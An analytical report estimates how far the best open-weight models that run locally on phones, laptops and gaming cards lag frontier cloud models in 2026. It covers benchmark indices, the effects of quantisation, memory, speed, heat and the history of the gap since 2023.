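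The ECI includes the older frontier models needed for this comparison but lacks the newest local models. In data Epoch AI collected on 1 September 2026, the strongest model that runs on a gaming card was Qwen3.6 35B A3B, with 145.0 points. The first frontier model to exceed that score was o3, with 147.1 points, in April 2025. Qwen3.6 35B A3B came out in April 2026, so it was 12 months behind at release.

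*The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 on 11 November 2026, 29 points ahead of Qwen3.6 35B A3B. By early December, almost 20 months had passed since o3's release. The 29 points and the 20 months both overstate the gap because they leave out all the local models released since April. Claude Fable 5.2 was also about 6 points above Epoch AI's frontier trend, which rises 14 points a year and would have reached 168 by mid-November, so about 6 of the 29 points come from one unusually strong release.

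A few models have scores on both the ECI and one of the Artificial Analysis indices, which makes it possible to estimate where the newer local models would stand on the ECI. The Progress Index figures for the two largest of them come from Artificial Analysis' *中型开放权重 AI 模型比较(40B-150B)*, the Chinese edition of its table of medium-sized open-weight models.

| Model | ECI, 1 September | Progress Index, early December | Intelligence Index, 23 November |
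|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 140.7 | 240 | – |
| Gemma 4 31B | 142.4 | 253 | – |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 142.5 | 255 | 5 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 143.1 | – | 12 |
| Qwen3.6 35B A3B | 145.0 | 260 | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 145.2 | – | 12 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 147.8 | – | 19 |

Among the four models with a Progress Index score, one ECI point corresponds to a little over 4 Progress Index points. At that ratio, the 47 Progress Index points between Gemma 4 31B and Qwen4 35B A3B would equal about 11 ECI points, or nine months of progress at the frontier's recent rate.

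If the relationship continues above 260, a score of 300 corresponds to an ECI of about 154. The first frontier model to reach that level was OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 155.1 in December 2025. The best gaming-card models would therefore be 12 months behind the frontier at the end of 2026.

The Intelligence Index gives a longer lag. Inkling 2 Mini scores 20 and MiniMax-M3 scores 19, which suggests an ECI of about 148 for Inkling 2 Mini. GPT-5 was the first frontier model above that, in August 2025, 16 months before December 2026. The lag may be longer because version 5 of the Intelligence Index consists largely of long agentic tasks.

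The estimate of 12 to 16 months has wide margins of error. The estimate based on the Progress Index extends a line fitted to four models far beyond the strongest of them. The one based on the Intelligence Index depends heavily on MiniMax-M3, whose ECI has a 90% interval from 143.4 to 150.5. Because developers tune their models for public tests, the true lag could be longer than either estimate.

An ECI between 148 and 154 would put the gaming-card models 20 to 26 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. If 5 ECI points correspond to a doubling of the METR time horizon, as they did when the index launched, the frontier model could complete tasks roughly 16 to 37 times as long as the gaming-card models could. Nobody has checked whether the relationship still holds for models this strong, so the multiple only roughly indicates the size of the gap.

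### Phones and 16 GB laptops

The best open-weight model small enough for most recent high-end phones is K2 Horizon 3.7B, which takes about 2 GB at 4 bits. It scored 239 on the Progress Index on 4 December 2026 in Artificial Analysis' *微型开放权重 AI 模型比较(≤4B)*, a table of models with up to 4 billion parameters. LFM3-1.7B followed with 229 and MiniCPM5-2B, from the Chinese group OpenBMB, with 222. The next model, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B, scored 196.

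These scores are less settled than those of larger models. In the 23 November English edition of Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Tiny Open Source AI Models (≤4B)*, LFM3-1.7B was third with 216 points. Eleven days later it had gained 13 points and was second. K2 Horizon 3.7B lost 3 points over the same period but led on both dates.

K2 Horizon 3.7B scored 8 on the Intelligence Index, 57 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. Its Progress Index score is almost the same as gpt-oss-120B's, which suggests an ECI of about 140. OpenAI's o1 was the first frontier model to exceed that level, in December 2024, 24 months earlier. K2 Horizon's Intelligence Index score suggests an ECI of about 143, which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first to exceed, in March 2025. The lag is therefore roughly 20 to 24 months. This estimate compares average performance, so a phone running K2 Horizon may not match o1 on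 every task.

Artificial Analysis' tables of open-weight models leave out phone makers' own models. Apple's on-device model has about 3 billion parameters, according to Edge0 (2026), a developer of models for personal devices. Google's Gemini Nano came in versions with 1.8 and 3.25 billion. These figures describe the generations before September 2026. The Apple and Google models are similar in size to the open-weight models in the table, but size alone is a poor guide to their ability. The twelve models in the table all have between 1 and 4 billion parameters, and their scores range from 172 to 239. According to Edge0, Apple has acknowledged that it did not design its model for agentic applications that need general world knowledge.

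Edge0 also says that a far larger model, the 35-billion-parameter Edge0-35B, runs at more than 37 tokens per second on an iPhone 18 Pro Max while using about 2.5 GB of memory. An ordinary model of that size needs 19 GB for its weights alone at 4 bits. If other testers confirm the speed, and if the model scores as well as others of its size, phone models could come much closer to those that run on a gaming card. Artificial Analysis' December tables don't include any Edge0 model.

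A laptop with 16 GB of memory can run a slightly stronger model than most phones can. K2 Horizon 7B takes just under 4 GB at 4 bits, which leaves room for the operating system and other programs. It scored 11 on the Intelligence Index, 54 points behind the frontier, and 256 on the Progress Index. Both scores suggest an ECI of about 144, which puts the lag at about 20 months, counted from the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

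### Laptops with 128 GB

The best model for the largest laptops is only slightly stronger than those for gaming cards, despite the extra memory. InclusionAI's Ling-3.2-air scored 307 on the Progress Index in early December, compared with 300 for Inkling 2 Mini. It scored 23.4 on the Intelligence Index, according to LLMBase's *AI Model Ranking (LLM Leaderboard)*, which republishes Artificial Analysis' scores. That is 42 points behind Claude Fable 5.2.

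Ling-3.2-air is a mixture-of-experts model with 124 billion parameters, 5.5 billion of them active. It takes about 67 GB at 4 bits. It has about as many active parameters as gpt-oss-120B, so it should run at a similar speed, around 40 to 60 tokens per second on a recent high-memory laptop.

No other model in the 40B to 150B table beats the leaders of the smaller class. Artificial Analysis ranks Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which has 120 billion parameters, second with 282 points. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B scores 240 points, or 60 fewer than Inkling 2 Mini. Until Ling-3.2-air came out on 23 November, someone with a 128 GB laptop could get better results from a 33B model than from any larger model in the table.

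DeepSeek V4 Flash could also fit on such a laptop if compressed to about 2.3 bits per parameter. Epoch AI gives its July version an ECI of 154.4, the highest score in the data for a model that could fit. That is about 20 points behind Claude Fable 5.2 and about 12 months behind the frontier, counted from GPT-5.2 Pro. But that score is for the model as DeepSeek serves it, and compressing the model this much may lower it.

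Ling-3.2-air's scores convert to an ECI of about 155 using the Progress Index and about 150 using the Intelligence Index. These correspond to GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5, the same two models as for the gaming card. The method is too coarse to show whether the extra memory narrows the gap by a month or two.

Edge0 makes the boldest claims in this class for Edge0-145B, an open-weight model released on 12 November 2026. It says the model's coding, reasoning and agentic abilities "rival frontier cloud models". It also reports more than 80 tokens per second on a laptop such as a MacBook Pro, with peak memory use of 29 GB.

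The design of Edge0-145B might let it run in so little memory despite its size. Each group of 64 experts shares two large blocks of weights, and every expert adds a small set of its own. The software keeps the experts it uses most often in the graphics processor's memory and fetches others as needed. It leaves about 48 GB of vocabulary data on the disk and reads only the parts required for the current text. Each step uses about 10 billion parameters.

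Edge0 gives a total of 29 GB, but it also describes an expert library of about 40 GB in system memory, which cannot fit within that total. The 29 GB figure may cover only the graphics processor's share, in which case a 32 GB laptop would not be enough. The parameter count is also hard to compare with those of other models, because the vocabulary data on the disk takes up more space than the expert library.

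The speed is plausible but high. At 4 bits, 10 billion active parameters require reading 5.4 GB per token, so a laptop with 614 GB/s of bandwidth could produce at most about 114 tokens per second with ordinary generation. Edge0 uses speculative decoding, in which the software predicts several tokens ahead and the model checks them in one pass, which can raise the limit when the predictions are good. All these figures are the company's own, and Edge0-145B is not among the twelve models in Artificial Analysis' December table for its size. The claim that it rivals frontier models can't be included in a measured comparison until an outside tester scores it on a common index.

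### The gap by device

The scores below are from version 5 of the Intelligence Index in late November 2026, and the frontier model is Claude Fable 5.2. Time lags are measured to early December. The gaming-card row also applies to a laptop with 32 GB of memory, which can hold the same models but runs them more slowly. Qwen4 35B A3B would share that row if models were chosen by their Progress Index scores.

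| Device | Best local model | Its score | Frontier score | Score gap | Time lag (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone, 12 GB | K2 Horizon 3.7B | 8 | 65 | 57 points | 20 to 24 months |
| Ordinary laptop, 16 GB | K2 Horizon 7B | 11 | 65 | 54 points | about 20 months |
| Gaming card, 24 or 32 GB | Inkling 2 Mini, level with Nanbeige4.3-33B | 20 | 65 | 45 points | 12 to 16 months |
| High-memory laptop, 128 GB | Ling-3.2-air | 23 | 65 | 42 points | 12 to 16 months |

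## Does the copy on a laptop perform as well as the published score?

Published scores usually come from a full-precision model running on a server. A good 4-bit copy on a laptop or gaming card does almost as well on most tests, and the difference probably adds about a month to the lag behind frontier models. At 3 bits or fewer, the loss is often much larger, especially for small models and long agentic tasks. Slow generation can reduce performance more than compression does. A 20,000-token answer takes minutes on a gaming card and about half an hour on many phones, and shortening the reasoning to save time makes the model considerably less capable.

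### Rounding weights in blocks

With one scale for each block, quantisation turns every weight into a small whole number, called a code:

code = round(weight ÷ scale)

restored weight = code × scale

At 4 bits the codes run from −8 to 7. If the largest weight in a block is 0.70, a scale of 0.10 gives it the code 7. At 2 bits the codes run only from −2 to 1, so the scale has to be 0.70 to give that weight the code 1.

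| Original weight | 0.12 | −0.33 | 0.70 | −0.21 | 0.02 | 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit code | 1 | −3 | 7 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| Restored from 4 bits | 0.10 | −0.30 | 0.70 | −0.20 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 2-bit code | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Restored from 2 bits | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |

The average error is 0.02 at 4 bits and about 0.16 at 2 bits, where four of the six weights become zero.

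One large weight can make rounding coarser for its whole block. If the 0.70 were 2.80, the 4-bit scale would have to be 0.40, and 0.12 would round to zero. Smaller blocks confine this effect to fewer weights but need more scales. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) describes blocks of 32, 64 or 128 weights as common. A 16-bit scale adds half a bit per weight in a block of 32 and an eighth of a bit per weight in a block of 128.

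Some methods improve on rounding each weight to the nearest code. GPTQ works through the model layer by layer and picks codes that keep each layer's output on sample text close to the original. AWQ finds the weights that affect the output most and rescales them so that rounding changes them less. Lian and colleagues tried several methods on a 4B reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, which averaged 72.5% on six reasoning benchmarks at full precision. The 4-bit copy made with AWQ averaged 73.2% and the one made with GPTQ averaged 71.6%, but the copy made with simple rounding averaged only 61.2%, 12 points below the AWQ copy.

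### Mixed precision and training at low precision

Rounding the weights harms some parts of a model more than others. In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts hold most of the weights, while every token passes through the attention layers, which relate it to earlier text. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that the 80.8 GB version of DeepSeek V4 Flash uses about 2 bits per weight for the experts that the router selects and 8 bits for attention, the shared experts and the output layer. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026) describes how the popular program llama.cpp also keeps some sensitive parts at higher precision.

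*Millie 2* (Krause, 2026) goes further, compressing Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model with 177 billion parameters, to an average of 2.54 bits per weight, or 56.3 GB. The experts get about 3 bits per weight, most other parts about 4.5, and a large lookup table for short word sequences only about 1. A second version averages 1.66 bits and takes 36.9 GB.

Training can recover some of the loss. Krause kept the codes fixed and trained only the scales, so that the compressed model's next-token probabilities moved back towards the original's. *Right On Q* (2026) describes training compressed Qwen3 models on reasoning they had generated themselves. A 4B model trained this way at 2 bits had a higher average score than an 8B model compressed to 2 bits by any of the competing methods.

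A developer can also release the model at 4 bits in the first place, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120B. The laptop and the server then run the same weights, so the published score needs almost no correction for rounding.

### Losses by task

General knowledge questions lose least. The table shows results from Lian and colleagues for two Qwen3 reasoning models compressed with GPTQ, as percentages correct.

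| Task | 4B model: 16 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 30B model: 16 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 60 | 56 | 58 | 80 | 80 | 78 |
| Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | 70 | 68 | 52 | 71 | 74 | 74 |
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 77 | 73 | 63 | 87 | 87 | 83 |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 92 | 90 | 88 | 89 | 90 | 84 |
| Tool use over several turns (BFCL) | 52 | 51 | 31 | 56 | 54 | 47 |

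The maths test has 30 questions and the tests in the three rows around it used 100 each, so differences of a few points mean little. At 4 bits, nearly all the differences are that small. At 3 bits, the 4B model lost 13 points in maths and 21 in tool use but only 2 in general knowledge, and the larger model's scores fell less. GPTQ was also among the methods that lowered scores least. With AWQ at 3 bits, the 4B model scored only 20% in maths.

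Copies at 4 bits tended to lose more accuracy as the input grew, according to *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (2025), which covers five open-weight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They also lost accuracy in languages other than English. Copies at 8 bits largely kept their accuracy at every length, but they take about twice the memory. At 8 bits, a 27B model needs at least 27 GB, which is more than a 24 GB card holds.

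On agentic tasks, a compressed model can make many more errors even when its final score barely changes. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 4 and Qwen models as customer service agents at 16, 8 and 4 bits. On telecom tasks, Gemma 4 31B scored 66.7% at 16 bits and 65.4% at 4 bits, but the share of its tool calls that named an unavailable tool rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. The benchmark allows ten failed calls per task. Counting only successes with at most two failed calls widened the gap between the 16-bit and 4-bit scores from 1.3 points to 16.7. Qwen3.6 27B rarely called unavailable tools at 16 bits, and 4-bit compression barely changed that. At 8 bits, no model's score fell significantly.

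Other agentic results vary widely. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) cites earlier work by Dong and colleagues, in which 4-bit compression lowered performance by 1% to 3% on tool use but by 10% to 15% on realistic applications. In *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs*, Hu (2026) tested two older models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and found that the scoring rule can reverse the result. With one prompt, the 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B had a recovery rate after tool failures that was 17.5 points higher than the 8-bit version's under one rule and 28.3 points lower under another.

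Below 3 bits, small models become unreliable. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026), a study of three models using tools in Polish, advises never running them below 3 bits for agentic work. Very large models seem to tolerate more. Krause tested both versions of Millie 2 on servers, with the same limits on expert selection that apply on a phone:

| Test | Original | 2.54 bits | 1.66 bits |
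|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 90.4% | 90.4% | 84.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 91.2% | 89.7% | 83.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 80.6% | 78.4% | 75.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 73.0% | 68.5% | 53.9% |

The 2.54-bit version still stores its experts at about 3 bits per weight and had extra training, so it does not contradict the advice from the Polish study. The 1.66-bit version lost 6 points on science questions and 19 on command-line tasks.

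### Memory for long reasoning

Long reasoning fills the key-value cache. If the cache takes 15 GiB, Epoch AI's figure for 20,000 tokens, and overhead takes another 2 GiB, a 24 GB card has this much left:

22.4 − 15 − 2 = 5.4 GiB for weights, or 5.8 GB

5.8 GB ÷ 0.54 bytes per parameter ≈ 11 billion parameters

The largest model that fits therefore drops from about 27B to about 11B parameters on the smaller card, and from 40B to about 25B on a 32 GB card. The 15 GiB figure is slightly low. Scaling the 6.6 GiB for 8,000 tokens proportionally gives 16.5 GiB, which would leave room for only about 8B on the smaller card.

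Newer designs need far less memory for the cache. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 48 layers, and 36 of them store a fixed-size summary instead of a key and a value for every token. The other 12 each store about 1.1 kB per token, at 8 bits per number. Together they use 13.5 kB per token, or 0.27 GB for 20,000 tokens, about a sixtieth of Epoch AI's figure. With a cache this small, a 24 GB card would have room for about 40B parameters. Qwen3.6 35B A3B also has 30 layers that store a fixed-size summary, according to the documentation of colibrì, a program for running large models at home. The 11B ceiling therefore applies mainly to older designs.

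The twelve remaining layers also use sparse attention, which picks out about 2,000 relevant earlier tokens for each new one. This cuts how much the processor reads but not how much it has to store.

### Waiting for 20,000 tokens

Compression makes each token faster to generate but can make the reasoning longer. In tests by Lian and colleagues, 4-bit GPTQ lengthened reasoning by 12% for the 4B model and 4% for the 30B model. At 3 bits, the increases were 49% and 19%, and AWQ nearly quadrupled the length of the 4B model's reasoning. The compressed models often repeated or rechecked earlier steps.

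The times below are for an answer that needs 20,000 tokens, including the reasoning.

| Device | Model | Tokens per second | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone (iPhone 16 Pro, 8 GB) | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 24, once hot | 14 minutes |
| Phone (same) | K2 Horizon 3.7B | about 10 (estimate) | 33 minutes |
| Ordinary laptop, 32 GB | Qwen4 35B A3B | 21 to 32 (estimate) | 10 to 16 minutes |
| High-memory laptop (M4 Max) | gpt-oss-120B | 40 to 60 | 6 to 8 minutes |
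| 24 GB graphics card | Inkling 2 Mini | 41 | 8 minutes |
| 24 GB graphics card | Qwen3.6 35B A3B | 105 | 3 minutes |

The estimate for K2 Horizon assumes that speed falls in proportion to model size. The estimate for the ordinary laptop assumes that the laptop reaches the same share of its theoretical limit as the M4 Max does when running gpt-oss-120B. The graphics card figures come from colibrì and describe a compact workstation card, so a top gaming card may be faster. Inkling 2 Mini is probably slower than Qwen3.6 because its looped design runs the middle layers three times.

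Most of these speeds come from short outputs, and generation slows as the text grows. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports a drop of 30% to 50% past about 10,000 tokens on Apple's M4 Max and M5 Max. If gpt-oss-120B starts at 50 tokens per second, that slowdown would make its answer take 8 to 10 minutes instead of 7.

### Heat and battery

Phones have no fan, so they slow down to avoid overheating. *LLM Inference at the Edge* (Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues, 2026) tested two phones running a 1.5B model by having them write the same long essay 20 times with one-second pauses. The iPhone 16 Pro peaked at 40 tokens per second, slowed sharply within the first 2,500 tokens and settled at 24. Samsung's Galaxy S24 Ultra, tested with the screen off and settings chosen to limit heat, settled at about 10 tokens per second, 15% below its peak. The iPhone used 5% of its battery for about 16,400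 tokens, and the Samsung used 7% for about 12,900.

Krause ran the 1.66-bit version of Millie 2 for an hour on an unplugged iPhone 18 Pro without a fan. It produced 29,001 tokens, about 8 per second, and the battery fell from 75% to 40%. At that rate, a 20,000-token answer takes 41 minutes and uses about a quarter of a full charge. The same version reached 16.9 tokens per second in its fastest short run, more than twice its average over the hour.

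Letting the phone rest does not seem to help. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) measures training, which is a different load from answering questions, but shows a similar drop to about half the cold speed. With every schedule of pauses tested, the phone did less work per hour than it did running continuously. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) points out that slowing down can also increase total energy use because the job takes longer.

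### Running from disk

Colibrì ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, on a laptop by reading part of the model from disk for each token. The model takes about 1.5 TB at 16 bits, and *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that it ran with 25 GB of memory.

vforno, in *Show HN*, explains the method. At 4 bits, the parts that every token needs take 9.9 GB and stay in memory. The other 370 GB consist of 19,456 experts of about 19 MB each, which stay on the disk. When the router selects an expert, the program reads it from the disk unless a recent token has already brought it into memory. Each token uses about 11 GB of experts, so a disk that reads 3 GB per second needs almost four seconds per token if none of them are in memory.

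| Machine | Model | Tokens per second | Time for 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop, 25 GB | GLM-5.2 | 0.05 to 0.1 | 2 to 5 days |
| Gaming PC, 16 GB card and 30 GB of memory | GLM-5.2 | 0.4 | 14 hours |
| AMD workstation, 128 GB | GLM-5.2 | 0.42 to 1.83 | 3 to 13 hours |
| Gaming PC, RTX 5080 and 32 GB of memory | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.5 to 1.6 | about 3.5 hours |
| iPhone 18 Pro, 12 GB | Millie 2, 2.54 bits | 8.8 | 38 minutes |

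The second row comes from *GLM 5.2 ds4 gguf*, which uses different software. The 0.42 is an independent result from Sleeping Robots' *Running a 744B Model on Strix Halo with Colibri*, and the 1.83 is colibrì's own figure for the same type of processor. Sleeping Robots got 0.42 only by letting the program skip the less important experts. The same machine ran an ordinary 35B mixture-of-experts model about 80 times as fast. At these speeds, GLM-5.2 might suit an overnight job, but not a conversation.

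Millie 2 is much faster because it uses only about 6.7 billion parameters per token and stores them in fewer bits. It also predicts which experts the next layer will need, starts reading them while the current layer is still computing, and favours experts already in memory. In Krause's tests, favouring those experts cut the typical number read from storage from five per layer to one. The scores above include its effect on quality. If outside testers confirm those scores, phones could run a far stronger model than K2 Horizon 3.7B, although slowly. The evidence so far comes from the developer, as it does for Edge0-145B, which also fetches experts as needed.

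### The effect on the gap

Epoch AI's formula roughly converts these losses to months. It requires each benchmark's slope, which is unknown here, so the estimates below use the range from 0.08 to 0.21 set by WeirdML and ARC-AGI. They also assume that the frontier gains 14 ECI points a year.

| Compression | Change in score | ECI points lost | Added lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30B model at 4 bits, tool use | 56% to 54% | 0.3 to 0.9 | under 1 month |
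| 177B model at 2.54 bits, command-line tasks | 73% to 69% | 1 to 3 | 1 to 2 months |
| 177B model at 1.66 bits, command-line tasks | 73% to 54% | 4 to 10 | 3 to 9 months |
| 4B model at 3 bits, tool use | 52% to 31% | 4 to 11 | 4 to 9 months |

On a gaming card or a 32 GB laptop, running a well-made 4-bit model probably adds about a month to the lag of 12 to 16 months. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* similarly estimates that a dense model loses 1 to 3 points on version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index when run at 4 bits. The loss could be larger for long documents, or for agents in settings where few errors are acceptable.

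Cutting the reasoning short lowers the score more. Switching reasoning off drops Qwen3.8 27B from 20 to 10 on version 5 of the Intelligence Index. Someone who does this to avoid a ten-minute wait widens the gap to Claude Fable 5.2 from 45 points to 55.

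## How has the gap changed since 2023?

Since 2023, the best open-weight models that run on a gaming graphics card have trailed the frontier by 3 to 15 months, with no lasting trend. Most estimates fall between 6 and 12 months. The gap in scores grew during 2026 because frontier models gained more points per month. The main evidence that local models were catching up comes from preference-vote data that ends in August 2025.

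### From Mistral 7B to Qwen3.5

The table lists a leading local model from each generation. All scores come from one fit of the ECI, which Epoch AI published in May 2026, so they are comparable. The frontier model is the one with the highest ECI on the day the local model came out. The time lag starts from the first frontier model with a higher ECI than the local one.

| Release | Local model | ECI | Frontier model of the day | ECI | Score gap | Time lag |
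|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Mistral 7B | 111.4 | GPT-4 | 126.0 | 15 points | unknown |
| June 2024 | Gemma 2 27B | 122.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 8 points | 15 months |
| December 2024 | Phi-4 (14B) | 131.2 | o1 | 142.8 | 12 points | 3 months |
| March 2025 | Gemma 3 27B | 131.1 | o1 | 142.8 | 12 points | 6 months |
| February 2026 | Qwen3.5 35B A3B | 144.9 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 12 points | 11 months |

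Mistral 7B scored slightly higher than Meta's LLaMA 65B, which was seven months older and had nine times as many parameters. Mistral 7B was far behind GPT-4 and also trailed GPT-3.5 Turbo, OpenAI's cheaper model, whose November 2023 version scored 118. The data has no score for any frontier model before GPT-4, so Mistral 7B's lag can't be calculated.

The top ECI score rose only 4 points between March 2023 and June 2024. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, which Epoch AI notes is longer than any model since. Google's Gemma 2 27B came within 8 points of the top score but scored below GPT-4, which was by then 15 months old.

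That lag depends on the version of GPT-4. The March 2023 version scored 126.0 and the June 2023 version scored 121.8, slightly below Gemma 2 27B. With the June version, the lag would be between four and eight months. That range can't be narrowed further because GPT-4 Turbo, released in November 2023, has no score.

In the second half of 2024, OpenAI's first reasoning models raised the top score by 13 points. Microsoft's Phi-4 came out a week after o1 and scored just above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the leader in June. By the ECI, it was only three months behind. But voters on LMArena (now Arena) rated Phi-4 at 1,258, below the June 2023 version of GPT-4 at 1,275, which would put Phi-4 at least 18 months behind. The three-month lag is therefore the least trustworthy in the table.

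The strongest local models of mid-2025, such as Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Qwen3 32B, have no ECI score. Mistral's Magistral Small has a score of 133.2, which put it nine months behind the frontier when it came out in June 2025. But it was not the best local model of the time. It scored 36 on the Intelligence Index of that period, while QwQ-32B had scored 48 three months earlier.

Epoch AI scored the version of Qwen3.5 35B A3B that Alibaba hosts. Its ECI is almost the same as the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, from March 2025. The 90% interval for Qwen's score runs from 141 to 151, which would allow any lag from 3 to 14 months even if the frontier scores were exact.

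### Epoch AI's study of August 2025

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best model that could run on a single gaming card matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, for open-weight models of any size, put the lag at 5 to 22 months.

The study limited models to 28 billion parameters while the RTX 4090 was Nvidia's top gaming card, and to 40 billion once the RTX 5090 replaced it. Epoch AI searched the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that ended in February 2025, and Artificial Analysis' data for the strongest models under the limit. It used Artificial Analysis' scores when they were available, then results from its own tests, and developers' figures, which tend to be slightly higher, only when it had neither.

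Epoch AI fitted two straight lines to scores by release date on each of four measures, one for the leading local models and one for the leading frontier models. The lag is the average distance between the two lines.

| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index (2025 version) | a mix of benchmarks | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | general knowledge | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 7.4 months |
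| LMArena | preference votes | 12.4 months |

The first three results overlap because the Intelligence Index included both MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond at the time. A curve that levels off at both ends suits tests scored from 0% to 100% better than a straight line, but Epoch AI got very similar results with both.

Local models had the longest lag on LMArena, at 12.4 months, but also showed the clearest sign of catching up there. They gained 125 Elo points a year, while frontier models gained 80. At the frontier's rate, the lag was worth about 83 points, and it was shrinking by 45 points a year. If both trends had continued, local models would have caught up around the middle of 2026. Yet at the end of 2026, the frontier still led the best models that run on gaming cards by 45 points on the Intelligence Index.

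Epoch AI lists several limitations. Developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer. The size limits assume only 8,000 tokens of text, which makes them generous for reasoning models. But the study counted only models that fit entirely in the card's memory at 4 bits, and relaxing that rule would modestly reduce the gap. The rule also puts mixture-of-experts models at a disadvantage, because they usually do worse than dense models with the same total number of parameters. Some potentially important models are missing because nobody had published scores for them.

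The early GPQA Diamond scores also measure the gap poorly, because they are close to chance. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing gets about 25%. Mistral 7B scored 18% and GPT-4 scored 31%.

### Swings around the trend

The study's straight lines hide large swings. The table uses the same data to compare the best local and frontier scores on five dates.

| Date | Intelligence Index: local | Frontier | Gap | LMArena: local | Frontier | Gap |
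|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | – | – | – | Vicuna-13B, 1,145 | GPT-4, 1,275 | 130 |
| Late June 2024 | Gemma 2 27B, 20 | GPT-4o, 30 | 10 | Gemma 2 27B, 1,286 | GPT-4o, 1,343 | 57 |
| Mid-December 2024 | Phi-4, 28 | o1, 52 | 24 | Gemma 2 27B, 1,286 | o1, 1,398 | 112 |
| Mid-March 2025 | QwQ-32B, 48 | o3-mini, 55 | 7 | Gemma 3 27B, 1,363 | o1, 1,398 | 35 |
| August 2025 | Qwen3 30B A3B, 53 | GPT-5, 69 | 16 | Qwen3 30B A3B, 1,382 | GPT-5, 1,461 | 79 |

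Both gaps widened sharply when o1 arrived, but three months later they were smaller than before its release. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model like o1, scored 22 points higher on the index than Qwen2.5 32B, an Alibaba model of the same size from six months earlier. Gemma 3 27B is not a reasoning model, but voters liked it almost as much as o1.

The narrow gaps of mid-March lasted less than two weeks. On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 65 on the index and 1,458 on LMArena. The gap widened from 7 to 17 points on the index and from 35 to 95 on LMArena.

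Whether the gap has narrowed or widened depends on the starting date. The LMArena gap was 130 points in September 2023, 57 in June 2024 and 79 in August 2025, so by the last date it had narrowed since 2023 but widened since June 2024.

### Qwen3.5 27B and Qwen3.8 27B

Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (April 2026) reported that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B scored 42 on version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index, level with GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 39, level with GPT-5 at its low setting. Gemma 3, the previous generation, had scored 10 a year earlier, and Qwen3's 235-billion-parameter flagship had scored 30.

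GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so Qwen3.5 27B was about eight months behind in mid-April. If Qwen3.5 27B was released alongside Qwen3.5 35B A3B in late February, it was six to seven months behind at release. The lag could be longer if an earlier frontier model had already scored 42. Although the two models matched overall, Qwen3.5 27B did better than GPT-5 on agentic tasks and much worse on factual recall.

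Meanwhile, the top frontier score had risen to 57, shared by Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, which made the gap 15 points. Later that month, Alibaba released Qwen3.6 27B, which scored 46, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 60, so the gap narrowed to 14 points.

In June, Artificial Analysis updated the index to version 4.1, which it describes as a shift towards agentic tasks (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It upgraded three tests and removed one, so scores from before and after the change can't be compared.

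In August, Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 on version 4.1.1, 11 points behind the frontier model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which scored 63 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Willison pointed out that Qwen3.8 27B had the same score as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna is the weakest of the three GPT-5.6 models that Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) lists for July, with 51 points to Terra's 55 and Sol's 59.

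That gap had been 25 points a few days earlier, before the release of Qwen3.8 27B cut it to 11. The best model in its size class until then was Qwen3.6 27B, which scored 38 according to a comment under anana_'s *Qwen3.8 27B scores 52 on Artificial Analysis*.

Qwen3.8 27B was about five or six months behind frontier cloud models, one of the shortest lags since 2023 for a model that runs on a gaming card. It scored one point below GLM-5.2, which was level with GPT-5.4 in yaroslavvb's comparison. OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 in early March.

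Qwen3.8 27B is further behind the frontier on other measures. Its scores on the Progress Index and on version 5 of the Intelligence Index are close to those of the best gaming-card models in December. The same conversion to the ECI puts it 8 to 12 months behind at its release.

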